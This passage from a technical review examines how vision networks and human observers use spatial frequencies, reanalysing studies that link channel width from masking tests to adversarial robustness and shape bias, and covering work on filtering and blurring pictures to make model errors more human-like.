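One might have expected training for robustness to narrow the networks' channels instead, because a network that ignored most frequencies would give an attacker fewer ways to change its answer.

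Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's channel might add a kind of robustness that adversarial training doesn't provide. They consider the wider channel a drawback of adversarial training, because the network resists attacks better but is impaired by noise in more bands. People have a narrow channel and cope with both attacks and noise, and across the networks a narrower channel goes with a higher shape bias. The researchers say that further experiments are needed to show whether the relationship is causal.

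They also cite the brain-inspired VOneNet, which its designers found to be more robust than an ordinary network. But its channel doesn't support their argument, because it is 4.2 octaves wide in the supplement's fit, slightly wider than ResNet-50's.

Two other groups confirmed, without fitting any channels, that adversarial training makes networks worse at recognizing objects in noise. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) tested five adversarially trained ResNet-50s and found that stronger training made them more vulnerable to random damage to the picture. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against attacks of $L_2$ size 3. Accuracy fell from 38 to 26 percent in uniform noise and from 84 to 32 percent on low-contrast pictures.

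### How much 66 percent means with ten networks

With so few networks, three predictors can fit the scores well by luck. If $p$ predictors have no relation to the scores of $n$ networks, the variance they explain on average is

$$\frac{p}{n-1}$$

For three predictors and ten networks, this is 3/9, or 33 percent. The usual correction for the number of predictors gives

$$R^2_{\text{adjusted}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1} = 1 - 0.34 \times \frac{9}{6} = 0.49$$

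Half the variance would still be a substantial share, but the regression may have included fewer than ten networks. The supplement lists the networks trained at sizes 1, 3 and 5 among those that failed the test without noise, and its table has no fit for size 0.5 either, which leaves six networks. The main text does give a width for size 1, so the regression may have included some of the other four.

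| Networks in the regression | Variance explained by chance, on average | Adjusted figure | Probability of at least 66 percent by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 49% | 7% |
| 8 | 43% | 41% | 19% |
| 6 | 60% | 15% | 46% |

With six networks, unrelated predictors would do this well almost half the time. Even with ten, the result is not significant at the conventional 5 percent level.

The significance tests are also hard to reconcile with a group of ten. Subramanian and colleagues ran 18 tests and counted a line as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. With ten networks, a single property would have to explain about 69 percent of the variance to pass, which is more than they report for all three properties combined. The highest figure on their plots is 48 percent, which would give a p-value of about 0.03 with ten networks. The group may have contained more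 than ten data points, or the calculation may contain an error.

### The relation disappears with a weaker attack

When Subramanian and colleagues used a weaker attack limit of 4/255 instead of 0.1 (25.5/255), they found no significant correlation between channel width and robustness in the adversarially trained group. Among the other networks, those with narrower channels still tended to be more accurate under attack.

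They think even a little adversarial training was enough to resist the weaker attack, so networks with very different amounts of training had nearly the same accuracy. That would leave almost no variation in accuracy for band width to predict.

This explains the missing correlation, but it is surprising that attacks of size 4/255 were so easy to withstand. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), a ResNet-50 with adversarial training was 59 percent accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures and only about 27 percent accurate under attacks of size 5/255. Weakly trained networks should do much worse, and an attack of size 25.5/255 should defeat nearly all of them.

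The attack limits may have been applied to pixel values after preprocessing, which divides them by a standard deviation of about 0.225. A limit of 0.1 would then correspond to about 5.7/255 on the original scale, and 4/255 to about 0.9/255. This would make both results easier to understand, but the paper doesn't specify the stage at which the limits were applied. Either way, the relation between width and robustness holds for one attack size and fails for another, so it would be premature to call it a general property of robust networks.

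### What adversarial training does to the channel

Subramanian and colleagues also use the series to argue that adversarial training itself widens the channel. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of unrelated networks, because the members of the series differ only in the strength of their training. They report that the width grows as the training gets stronger. The six fits in the supplement show a less regular pattern:

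| Attack size in training ($L_2$) | Width (octaves) | Centre (cycles per image) | Peak noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 33 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 39 | 1.08 |
| 0.03 | 3.9 ± 0.3 | 28 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 ± 0.3 | 28 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 ± 0.5 | 34 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 30 | 1.01 |

The channel width falls before it rises, and most of the increase comes from the network trained at 0.25, whose width is the least certain. The first network in the series, a ResNet-50 with no adversarial training, has a channel about half an octave wider than that of the other ordinary ResNet-50, so differences of half an octave within the series may mean little. Peak noise sensitivity does not rise, so any evidence that it is related to robustness in this group must come from networks missing from the table.

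Lower accuracy could also widen the measured channel, because the 50 percent criterion exaggerates the width for weak networks. The masking test uses low-contrast pictures, which Gavrikov and colleagues' results show adversarially trained networks recognize poorly. A criterion tied to each network's noise-free accuracy would reduce this problem and also give a channel for the networks that failed the original test. Adversarial training probably makes networks vulnerable to noise in more bands, but it is uncertain how much of the widening reflects a change in the frequencies they use.

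The series also contradicts the idea that a higher shape bias requires a narrow channel. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that shape bias rose consistently with the strength of adversarial training. In Gavrikov and colleagues' comparison, the share of cue-conflict images that ResNet-50 named by shape rose from 17 to 44 percent. If adversarial training widens the channel, shape bias and width rise together in this series, whereas across the 76 networks shape bias falls as width rises. However, in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), an adversarially trained network still had a shape bias well below the human range.

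Gavrikov and colleagues explain the increase by arguing that attacks alter the middle and high frequencies where texture lies, so a network trained to resist them relies more on low frequencies, which carry the overall shape. The channel could then widen even as the network uses texture less. The centre frequencies in the table do not fall steadily, but six coarse fits could easily miss a moderate fall.

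The series can't show whether channel width itself affects robustness. Stronger training improves resistance to attack and, at least as measured, widens the channel. Width and robustness would therefore rise together even if width had no effect on robustness, or if a wide channel did some harm that the other effects of training outweighed. So the positive correlation neither supports nor refutes Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that narrower channels would help. A direct test has to change the frequencies a network relies on and then attack it, as *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) does.

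## A second test on 48 networks of one architecture

The 76 networks in the 2023 study differed in architecture, training data and training method, and any of these differences could explain the link between the band and the other scores. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 networks that differed only in training method. All were ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet.

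### How mixing architectures can create a correlation

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a set of networks are convolutional and half are transformers. The convolutional networks have channels about 4 octaves wide and a shape bias of about 0.2, while the transformers have channels about 3 octaves wide and a shape bias of about 0.5. Within each half, width and shape bias vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.25 octaves and 0.1. Width explains 55 percent of the variance in shape bias across the combined set, but within each half, networks with narrower channels are no more shape-biased than the rest. The correlation comes from the difference between the two architectures, so it gives no reason to expect that narrowing a network's channel would raise its shape bias.

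Something similar may have happened with shape bias and ordinary accuracy. Their correlation is −0.76 among the 48 ResNet-50s, so networks that rely more on shape tend to be less accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of +0.26 across 326 networks of many architectures. Those networks were also trained on datasets of very different sizes, so architecture may not be the only reason for the change of sign.

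### The networks and the new masking test

Fifteen of the 48 networks belong to an adversarially trained series. Ten of these are the $L_2$ networks from the 2023 study, including the one with attack size 0, and the other five were trained against $L_\infty$ attacks of 0.5/255 to 8/255. Another twelve networks learned from altered pictures, and ten were trained with improved recipes from two software libraries, timm and torchvision. Six learned without labels before a final stage with labels, and three learned from style-transferred pictures. The last two are an ordinary ResNet-50 and one whose filters stayed at random values.

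Gavrikov and Keuper changed the masking test in three ways:

| | 2023 test | 2024 test | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs per condition | about 30, different in each condition | the same 50,000 in every condition | sampling error |
| Categories | 16 | 1,000 | the need to combine ImageNet's categories |
| Criterion | 50 percent correct | half the network's accuracy on low-contrast pictures without noise | wide channels in networks that start near 50 percent |

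With 50,000 photographs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent falls from about 9 percentage points to 0.2. Noise in a band also can't look harmful just because it was added, by chance, to hard photographs.

Subramanian and colleagues used sixteen categories because people can't memorize 1,000. The 2024 study involved no people, so each network could answer in the 1,000 categories it had learned. As a result, the new widths can't be compared with the human channel or the 2023 widths. The ordinary ResNet-50's channel was 5.7 octaves wide in the 2024 study, compared with 4.0 in 2023, probably because less noise is enough to halve accuracy when there are 1,000 possible answers.

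Normalizing the criterion matters most for adversarially trained networks, which do badly at low contrast. Gavrikov and colleagues found this weakness outside ResNet-50 as well: in their 2023 study, adversarial training cut a small vision transformer's accuracy on a contrast test from 99 to 48 percent. The normalized criterion allowed the 2024 study to include the networks with strong adversarial training that had failed the original test.

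The normalization is necessary with 1,000 categories. Without it, 27 of the 48 networks have a fitted width of 11,295 octaves, according to the supplement to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. These networks presumably scored below 50 percent in every band even with the weakest noise, which leaves a flat line with no channel to fit.

The new test is still coarse because its thresholds are rounded to a few noise strengths, and using more photographs does not fix that. The 48 networks have only 20 different fits. Thirteen networks share a width of 4.74 octaves, including all six that learned without labels and the one with random filters. Ten adversarially trained networks have widths between 7.4 and 10.5 octaves, which exceed the 7 octaves covered by the test's seven one-octave noise bands. Those widths show that noise impaired recognition in nearly every band, but their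 exact values are extrapolations.

### Four kinds of benchmark

Gavrikov and Keuper averaged each network's accuracy within four groups of tests:

- **In-distribution pictures** resemble the training photographs. This group contains ImageNet's validation set, the same set with corrected labels, and a newer set collected in the same way.
- **Corruptions** include 29 kinds of artificial damage. The group also contains 7,500 undamaged photographs that networks find unusually hard.
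- **Concepts** are sketches, cartoons, paintings, toys and style-transferred photographs of ImageNet objects.
- **Adversarial attack** is projected gradient descent with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5/255 and 40 steps.

The attack limit is about a fiftieth of the main limit used in 2023. Under that stronger attack, most ordinary networks scored too low to differ much, while in this test the networks outside the adversarial series score between 12 and 51 percent. But the step size, 2/255, is four times the limit, so each step pushes nearly every pixel to the edge of the allowed range. Smaller steps might find more effective perturbations, so the true robustness may be lower.

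A small attack also makes it hard to distinguish the most robust networks. The network trained against attacks of 8/255 scores 54.5 percent on clean pictures and 52.6 percent under attack. Its score under attack is limited almost entirely by its accuracy on clean pictures, and several networks trained against weaker attacks score higher.

The researchers measured each relation with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the networks on two scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s two ranks, and no networks are tied,

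$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if both scores put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. One very wide channel can't dominate it the way it could dominate a straight-line fit. To test significance, the researchers shuffled the scores many times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a correlation at least as strong as the original. They treated a result as significant if this happened in fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles.

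### Width, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity

The table gives the significant correlations for all 48 networks, for the 15 in the adversarial series, and for the other 33. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

| Benchmark | Width: all | Width: adversarial | Width: others | Peak: all | Peak: adversarial | Peak: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.57 | +0.30 | +0.81 | – |
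| Corruptions | −0.76 | −0.62 | −0.54 | – | +0.81 | – |
| Concepts | −0.31 | – | – | – | – | −0.38 |
| Adversarial attack | +0.49 | +0.65 | – | −0.43 | – | −0.39 |

Centre frequency has no significant correlation with any benchmark in any group. The three channel properties have 36 tests in total, so about two would be significant by chance if nothing were related. The weaker correlations, such as +0.30 and −0.31, are therefore not very reliable.

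In the published measurements, the adversarially trained networks have the widest channels, and recalculating the correlation between channel width and accuracy under attack for that group gives +0.65, as in the table. The paper's discussion reverses some of the table's signs, describing this correlation as negative and placing these networks among the narrowest.

At first sight, the width column supports a modified version of the 2023 hypothesis. Networks with narrower channels are more accurate on ordinary and corrupted pictures, and wider channels are associated only with better resistance to adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a narrower channel may be necessary for good performance on tests other than adversarial attacks.

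The networks' individual measurements make this less convincing. Among the 33 networks outside the adversarial series, the ten with improved training recipes have some of the narrowest channels, from 3.7 to 4.7 octaves. All but one of these ten are also more accurate on in-distribution pictures than any of the other 23. Without the ten, the correlation between width and in-distribution accuracy changes from −0.57 to about +0.2, which is not significant. The recipes may have improved accuracy and narrowed the channel independently. Using a single architecture removes one source of misleading correlations, but differences between groups of training methods can still create them.

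The +0.65 correlation with accuracy under attack also depends on the contrast between networks with little or no adversarial training and those with a substantial amount. Networks trained at $L_2$ sizes from 0 to 0.1 have channels 5.7 to 6.5 octaves wide and accuracies under attack of 19 to 54 percent. The other ten networks in the series have wider channels, and most of them are more accurate under attack. But among those ten, the correlation between width and accuracy under attack is about −0.1, so width barely predicts accuracy under attack for these more strongly trained networks.

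Peak noise sensitivity is barely measurable here. It is exactly 1.00 for 34 of the 48 networks, which corresponds to a fitted curve with a height of 4, the top of the scale. Gavrikov and Keuper see this clustering as a sign of a problem with the test. In the adversarial series, only six networks are below 1.00, all of them among the most strongly trained. They are also among the least accurate on ordinary pictures, which probably explains both correlations of +0.81.

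### Shape bias rises with width

Among the networks studied in 2023, those with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper found the opposite across the 48 ResNet-50s, with a correlation of +0.62 between channel width and shape bias. Shape bias did not correlate significantly with centre frequency, and its correlation with peak noise sensitivity was −0.48.

Much of this reversal comes from adversarial training, which raises shape bias and widens the channel. Without the adversarial series, the correlation between width and shape bias falls to about +0.45. Without the ten improved recipes as well, it falls to about −0.3, which has the same sign as the 2023 trend but is not significant with 23 networks. So the direction of the relation depends on which kinds of training the sample includes.

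Shape bias is loosely connected to channel width across individual networks. The most shape-biased network, which learned only from style-transferred pictures, has a shape bias of 0.81 and a channel 4.4 octaves wide. The second most shape-biased, an adversarially trained network, has a shape bias of 0.72 and a channel 7.5 octaves wide. The network with the narrowest channel, at 3.7 octaves, has a shape bias of only 0.17.

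There is also reason to expect some shape-biased networks to be easily disturbed by noise. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained on differently altered pictures and found that those with more shape bias usually did better on changes of style but worse on noise. If this greater vulnerability to noise extended to more bands, the masking test would register it as a wider channel.

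Gavrikov and Keuper also measured accuracy on low-pass and high-pass filtered pictures, relative to accuracy on unfiltered ones. Networks with wider channels tended to do better with low frequencies alone (a correlation of +0.59) but worse with high frequencies alone (−0.79). If a wide channel meant that a network could use a wide range of frequencies, both correlations should have been positive.

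This may again reflect the contrast between adversarial training and the other methods, and even the best network kept only about 13 percent of its usual accuracy with high frequencies alone. Still, the result fits poorly with the proposal that wide channels lead networks to use texture by giving them access to fine detail, because adversarially trained networks have the widest channels in the study and recognize almost nothing from high frequencies alone.

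### The original test and the vision transformers

To see how much their results depended on the new procedure, Gavrikov and Keuper also ran the original sixteen-category test on their networks. They found no clear correlations across the whole set, only within the adversarial series. When they normalized the accuracies but kept the sixteen categories, centre frequency was related to accuracy on in-distribution and corrupted pictures. That relation would disappear without a few adversarially trained networks at the end of the range.

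Neither version reproduced the strong correlations between width and accuracy. The channel properties measured with sixteen categories also did not correlate with those of the same networks measured with 1,000. The researchers consider their own measurements more accurate, and their much larger set of photographs supports this. But the number of categories also differed, and telling a dog from a truck may depend on different frequencies than telling two breeds of dog apart. A sixteen-category test with thousands of photographs per condition would show whether sampling error or the task caused the disagreement. Until then, it is risky to treat a single width as a fixed property of a network.

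They also tested ViT-B/16 vision transformers trained with five methods, all on ImageNet alone, and plotted the results beside those for ResNet-50. They report no separate correlations for the transformers, and five methods are too few to establish whether the ResNet-50 results hold for another architecture.

### Which of the 2023 relations survive

Of the earlier findings that held up, the effect of adversarial training on channel width has the best support. In the $L_2$ series the width stays at 5.7 octaves up to size 0.03, rises to 7.9 at size 0.25, and then levels off. The rise in the 2023 series was less regular, and low accuracy could have caused part of it. The normalized criterion makes that explanation less likely but may not rule it out. At 20 percent contrast an adversarially trained network is already close to the limit of what it can recognize, so a little noise in any band might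 halve its remaining accuracy.

In the adversarial series, networks with wider channels still resist attack better, but this is only partly a replication because ten of the fifteen networks are the same as in 2023. The other 33 networks show no significant relation, so the 2023 finding that ordinary networks with narrower channels resist attack better did not replicate. The general link between narrow channels and shape bias did not replicate either, nor did any predictive value of centre frequency.

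That doesn't prove that architecture produced the original correlations, because the new study also used a different masking test, a much weaker attack and a different mix of training methods. It also left out the large datasets used to train many of the shape-biased networks of 2023. On their poster, Gavrikov and Keuper caution that their conclusions may apply only to ImageNet. Even for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, none of the 48 networks has a channel narrower than 3.7 octaves, so the sample can't show what would happen if training narrowed the channel to near the human width.

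## Filtering the image instead of masking it

Filtering an image removes some of its frequencies without changing the network, so it can test how a single network performs when it has to rely on other frequencies. Comparing networks with different channels can't show this. The same test works on people. Masking shows which noise impairs recognition, while filtering shows which information is enough for it, and the two methods can give different results for the same observer.

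### One reader, two answers

Filtering can reveal that a reader is able to use frequencies they ignore in a masking experiment. Suppose a reader names ordinary letters through a channel centred on 3 cycles per letter. Noise at 3 cycles per letter spoils recognition, but equally strong noise at 12 has no effect, so masking puts the reader's band at 3. The experimenter then removes the noise and filters out everything below 8 cycles per letter, which leaves thin outlines along the edges of the strokes. The reader can still name the letters from this fine detail, which they ignored when the lower frequencies were present.

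According to Young and Smithson, Majaj and colleagues found this difference in real readers. When the researchers added filtered noise to ordinary letters, people kept using the same channel. When they filtered letters of a fixed size, the channel moved with the filter, but doubling the filter's centre frequency less than doubled the channel's.

Filtering also gives ambiguous results. If recognition fails, the observer may be unable to use the remaining frequencies, or they may not contain enough information for anyone. If it succeeds, the remaining frequencies are sufficient, but the observer may ignore them when the whole image is available. Masking is further complicated because noise adds false detail as well as hiding real detail, so it can impair recognition even in a band the observer could do without.

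### Letters and faces in narrow bands

An ideal observer can show whether a filtered picture still contains enough information to identify its subject. In *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) used one to study how people identify ten capital letters and the faces of ten people they knew well. They gave all the letters the same Fourier spectrum, and did the same for the faces, so that no item could be identified by its strength at a particular frequency. They then filtered the pictures into bands one or two octaves wide. Each picture was 4 degrees high and appeared for 0.43 seconds in flickering white noise, and the participant then clicked on one of ten thumbnails.

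The two people who took the one-octave test could identify letters in six of the seven bands, with centres from 1.1 to 35 cycles per letter, and failed only at 70. Their efficiency was nearly constant from 2.2 to 35, at around half a percent, and was the same for unfiltered letters. Majaj and colleagues' formula would put the channel for ordinary letters of this size at roughly 4 to 5 cycles per letter. In the band centred at 35, the observers were therefore identifying letters with no loss of efficiency from detail about three octaves above the band that a masking experiment would be expected to give.

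Oruç and Landy point out that this even efficiency seems to conflict with the narrow band found in masking experiments. They don't find the narrow band surprising, because in their calculations an ideal observer with human contrast sensitivity has one too. When the whole letter is visible, this observer gives most weight to the frequencies where the letter stands out best from all the noise, including the noise inside the visual system. When a filter removes those frequencies, the observer uses the remaining ones.

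By contrast, the same two people could identify faces in only one or two of the seven one-octave bands, at 8.8 or 17.5 cycles per face, although the ideal observer succeeded in all seven. The screen's limited contrast does not explain this, because one observer still performed near chance in the other bands when the faces were shown at full contrast without noise. With bands two octaves wide, three observers identified faces at 6.2 cycles per face and above but not at 1.5. Their efficiency fell by a factor of 3 to 16 between 6.2 and 49.5 cycles per face, while the corresponding fall for letters was at most about threefold.

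One observer repeated the two-octave test with noise confined to the same band as the picture. This made no difference for letters, so noise outside the band had not impaired recognition, and the observer's channel must have shifted to whichever band the filter kept. For faces, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 when the noise outside the band was removed, which suggests that people combine information about a face over more than two octaves. This hints that a narrow channel may not be enough for every kind of object, though the evidence comes from only one person.

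The absolute efficiencies depend heavily on the type of noise. Gold and colleagues found that efficiency for letters was three to nine times as high with still noise as with flickering noise, because people don't average over successive frames as well as an ideal observer does. This explains most of the gap between their efficiency of half a percent and other researchers' 12 to 16 percent.

Raw performance can also be misleading about which band is most useful. In Parish and Sperling's experiment, people were most sensitive to letters filtered at about 20 cycles per letter, but most efficient at 1.5. The ideal observer improved more than people did at the higher frequency, so people used a smaller share of the information there.

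### The same three observers, tested both ways

Hall and colleagues measured the letter band by both masking and filtering in the same three people, which removes differences in observers and equipment. In the filtering test, they removed more and more of the letter's spatial frequencies, starting from either the highest or the lowest. The threshold stayed level until they removed frequencies that the observer needed, and then rose. They plotted threshold against cutoff frequency for each direction and took the cutoff where the two curves crossed as the centre of the band.

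| Letter height (degrees) | Centre from filtered letters (cycles per letter) | Centre from filtered noise | Width from filtered letters (octaves) | Width from filtered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.73 | 1.9 |

The band centres agree to within a third of an octave at every size, which is good evidence that both methods find the same preferred frequencies, but the widths differ about threefold. Hall and colleagues suggest that people switched channels to avoid the filtered noise, which would make the band look wider.

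The definition of the edges may explain most of the difference without any switching. Each edge lies where the log threshold contrast is halfway between its lowest value and its value at the centre. If a reader has a fixed filter, removing half of the useful letter energy raises the threshold contrast by a factor of only about 1.4. White noise raised it about sevenfold for the 1.3-degree letters, so the halfway points enclose far more of the filter in the masking test. With the same bell-shaped filter in both tests, the edges enclose its middle 41 percent in the filtering test and its middle 83 percent in the masking test, which makes the masking width about 2.5 times the filtering width.

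### How much detail is enough

Low-pass filtering shows how little detail people need to recognize an image, and the amount varies with the task. People can still name a letter 80 percent of the time when it is blurred to 0.9 cycles per letter. Kwon and Legge calculate that such a letter holds about as much detail as a grid of two by two samples. If each sample could only be black or white, the grid could form at most 16 patterns, too few for the 26 letters of the alphabet. Readers must therefore use shades of grey to identify severely blurred letters, which they don't need to do for sharp black ones.

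For simple three-dimensional shapes, Braje and colleagues found that detail finer than about 6 cycles per object made little difference to performance. Toy tanks are harder to tell apart, and in an older experiment that Gold and colleagues summarize, people made the fewest errors with frequencies beyond 28.6 cycples per picture width. For faces, estimates of the best frequency run from 1 to more than 25 cycles per face. Some of this spread comes from differences in method, but the same filter also removes more information from some sets of pictures than from others. A single cutoff for the detail people need would therefore mean little without a list of the alternatives they had to choose from.

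### Filtered photographs and robust networks

Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, model-vs-human, is a standard comparison between people and networks. Its 17 sets of altered pictures include low-pass and high-pass filtered photographs. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise intended to stop them processing it further.

At first, people were typically more accurate than networks on the distorted pictures. Wolff and colleagues report an average accuracy over the 17 sets of 72 percent for people, 78 percent for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open version of CLIP, and 80 percent for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. It is therefore no longer generally true that people can recognize distorted pictures that networks can't, though these averages don't show how the models do on filtered pictures in particular.

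Filtering has also linked adversarial robustness to reliance on low frequencies, as in Zhe Li and colleagues' *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* (2023). Consistent with this, the adversarially trained networks among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 ResNet-50s recognized almost nothing from high frequencies alone. But masking shows that adversarial training widens a network's channel, which seems to mean that the network uses more frequencies, including high ones.

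To see how both can be true, suppose that a network adds up the evidence for the right category from three bands and needs a total of at least 5 to name a low-contrast picture correctly. Removing a band takes its evidence out of the total. Adding noise to the band lowers the total by twice as much, because the noise replaces that evidence with equally strong evidence for a wrong category.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
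|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the low, middle and high bands | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| High band removed | 4, wrong | 5, right |
| Low band removed | 7, right | 3, wrong |
| Noise in the low band | 6, right | 0, wrong |
| Noise in the middle band | 2, wrong | 2, wrong |
| Noise in the high band | 0, wrong | 4, wrong |

Filtering shows that the adversarially trained network depends on the low band and does not need the high one. Masking gives it the wider channel, because noise in any of the three bands makes it fail. The network has so little margin for error that noise in even a less important band can make it misclassify the image.

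Gavrikov and colleagues found that real adversarially trained networks do have little margin for error on low-contrast pictures. A channel can also widen by extending to lower frequencies, which would increase the network's reliance on them. Testing these networks with full-contrast pictures and weaker masking noise would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a wide channel in a masking test is poor evidence that a network makes good use of all the frequencies in that channel.

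### Blurring the pictures that a model sees

The most direct test of whether frequency explains the differences between people and networks began with Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text. In 2023 Jaini and colleagues used Imagen as a classifier and found that it had a shape bias of 0.99 and the most human-like pattern of errors of any model then tested. They thought this might be because it was trained to generate pictures, or because of the noise used in that training. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes everything above 32 cycles per image along each axis.

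To test whether the shrinking was enough, they gave blurred or shrunken pictures to models that don't generate anything. They did not retrain the models, whereas earlier work had mostly trained networks on blurred images. Their main measure was error consistency, the agreement beyond chance between two observers about which images they get wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

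Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. Two observers who each score 80 percent would match on 68 percent of pictures by chance. If they match on 80 percent, half of each observer's errors are on pictures that the other also gets wrong, and κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
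|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| the same, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| the same, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| the same, with a learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Blur alone gave the OpenCLIP model higher error consistency than Imagen and closed half the gap between Imagen and the average agreement between two people. Generative training is therefore not needed to explain Imagen's human-like errors. Blur also raised shape bias and error consistency in almost every network tested, including convolutional networks, with the largest gains in OpenCLIP models that divide the image into small patches.

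The best blur was a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. On a 224-pixel picture, it multiplies the contrast at frequency $u$ by

$$e^{-u^2/2s^2}, \qquad s = \frac{224}{2\pi \times 2.5} \approx 14.3 \text{ cycles per image}$$

That blur leaves 94 percent of the contrast at 5 cycles per image, 62 percent at 14, 15 percent at 28, and less than a tenth of a percent at 56. Blurring slightly more made the errors less like human errors again, but shape bias kept rising.

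This result bears on the disputed position of the human object channel. The best blur leaves only 2 percent of the contrast at 39.6 cycles per image, the channel centre that Subramanian and colleagues reported in 2023, but 41 percent at 19 cycles per image, the figure that Subramanian and colleagues gave in 2026. The lower figure fits better, though the 2023 observers had unlimited viewing time and those in the benchmark had a fifth of a second.

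The blur also helps test whether the upper edge of a network's channel controls its use of texture. It weakens high-frequency noise as much as high-frequency detail, so in a masking test it would lower the upper edge but barely move the lower edge. The network's weights stay the same, so the change in shape bias can't be due to differences in architecture or training, as it could be in the comparisons between networks.

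But shape bias can rise even if the model recognizes no more shapes than before. Suppose that it originally answers with the shape on 60 of 100 cue-conflict images and with the texture on the other 40. If blur leaves the 60 shape answers unchanged and turns all but 2 or 3 of the texture answers into answers that match neither cue, shape bias rises from 0.60 to about 0.96. Wolff and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that average accuracy fell by only 6 percentage points. Separate counts of shape and texture answers would show how much of the increase came from better recognition of shape.

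### The filter learned from human errors

A Gaussian blur is only one of many possible filters, so the researchers also used a computer to search for the one that best reproduced human errors. They kept the OpenCLIP model fixed and adjusted a grid of 112 by 112 values, each setting how much of one frequency and orientation passes through the filter. They tried to make the model's pattern of right and wrong answers match a target pattern chosen for maximum agreement with the human observers. The result was a low-pass filter that looks much like the best Gaussian.

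The fitted filter's small advantage, 0.38 against 0.37, isn't meaningful by itself, because the filter has 12,544 values and the researchers fitted and tested it on the same benchmark of fewer than 12,000 pictures. They limited overfitting by smoothing the filter and penalizing large values. However, the penalty may have favored a low-pass filter. High frequencies are weak in photographs, and changing them usually affects the model's answers least, so the penalty would tend to remove them even if they didn't reduce the model's agreement with people.

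A separate test makes the low-pass result more credible. Removing low frequencies instead sharply reduced the model's accuracy, and error consistency was low. The model learned from whole photographs and may need those frequencies to work at all. These results don't show that people depend on the lowest frequencies, since masking suggests that people largely ignore them.

### Contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds

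Wolff and colleagues argue that blur makes a model's errors more like people's because the people in the benchmark also saw a blurred picture. The eye's optics weaken fine detail, and the first stages of neural processing weaken it further. Contrast sensitivity reflects both losses and depends on how long the picture is visible.

With long viewing, it peaks at around 3 cycles per degree. With flicker or very brief presentation, sensitivity to coarse patterns holds up better than sensitivity to fine ones, and the curve becomes closer to a low-pass filter. The researchers calculated the curve for a 200-millisecond picture from a model that Donald Kelly published in 1979, based on moving and flickering gratings:

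$$S_{\text{box}}(f, T) = \left[\int S(f, f_t)^2\, T^2\, \mathrm{sinc}^2(\pi f_t T)\, df_t\right]^{1/2}$$

Here $S(f, f_t)$ is the sensitivity to a grating of spatial frequency $f$ that flickers $f_t$ times a second, and $T$ is 0.2 seconds. A picture that appears and disappears abruptly contains many flicker rates, and the squared sinc function gives the share of each. The integral adds up the eye's response over all of them.

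The Gaussian that best fits the resulting curve has a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the most human-like errors. This match is a weaker test than it seems because the researchers weighted the fit by $1/f^2$, the power of natural images along a single line through the spectrum. About 90 percent of the weight falls below 3 cycles per degree, or 9 cycles per image at the benchmark's picture size, so the fit depends little on where the fine detail disappears. They report that other exponents near 2 give similar results. Weighting every octave equally, as the two-dimensional spectrum of photographs would suggest, would be a harder test.

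Using the sensitivity curve itself as the filter provides a better argument. It gave an error consistency of 0.365, practically the same as with the best Gaussian, although nobody had tuned the curve to match the errors of people or models. Chung and colleagues had explained the letter channel in a similar way.

The explanation assumes that contrast sensitivity determines how well people see the detail in a photograph, which the experiment doesn't test. Contrast sensitivity describes the faintest pattern that people can detect, and much of the detail in an ordinary photograph is far above that limit. People may see such detail at close to its full contrast even at frequencies where their sensitivity is poor. In that case, the blur would remove detail that people see but don't use when they name objects.

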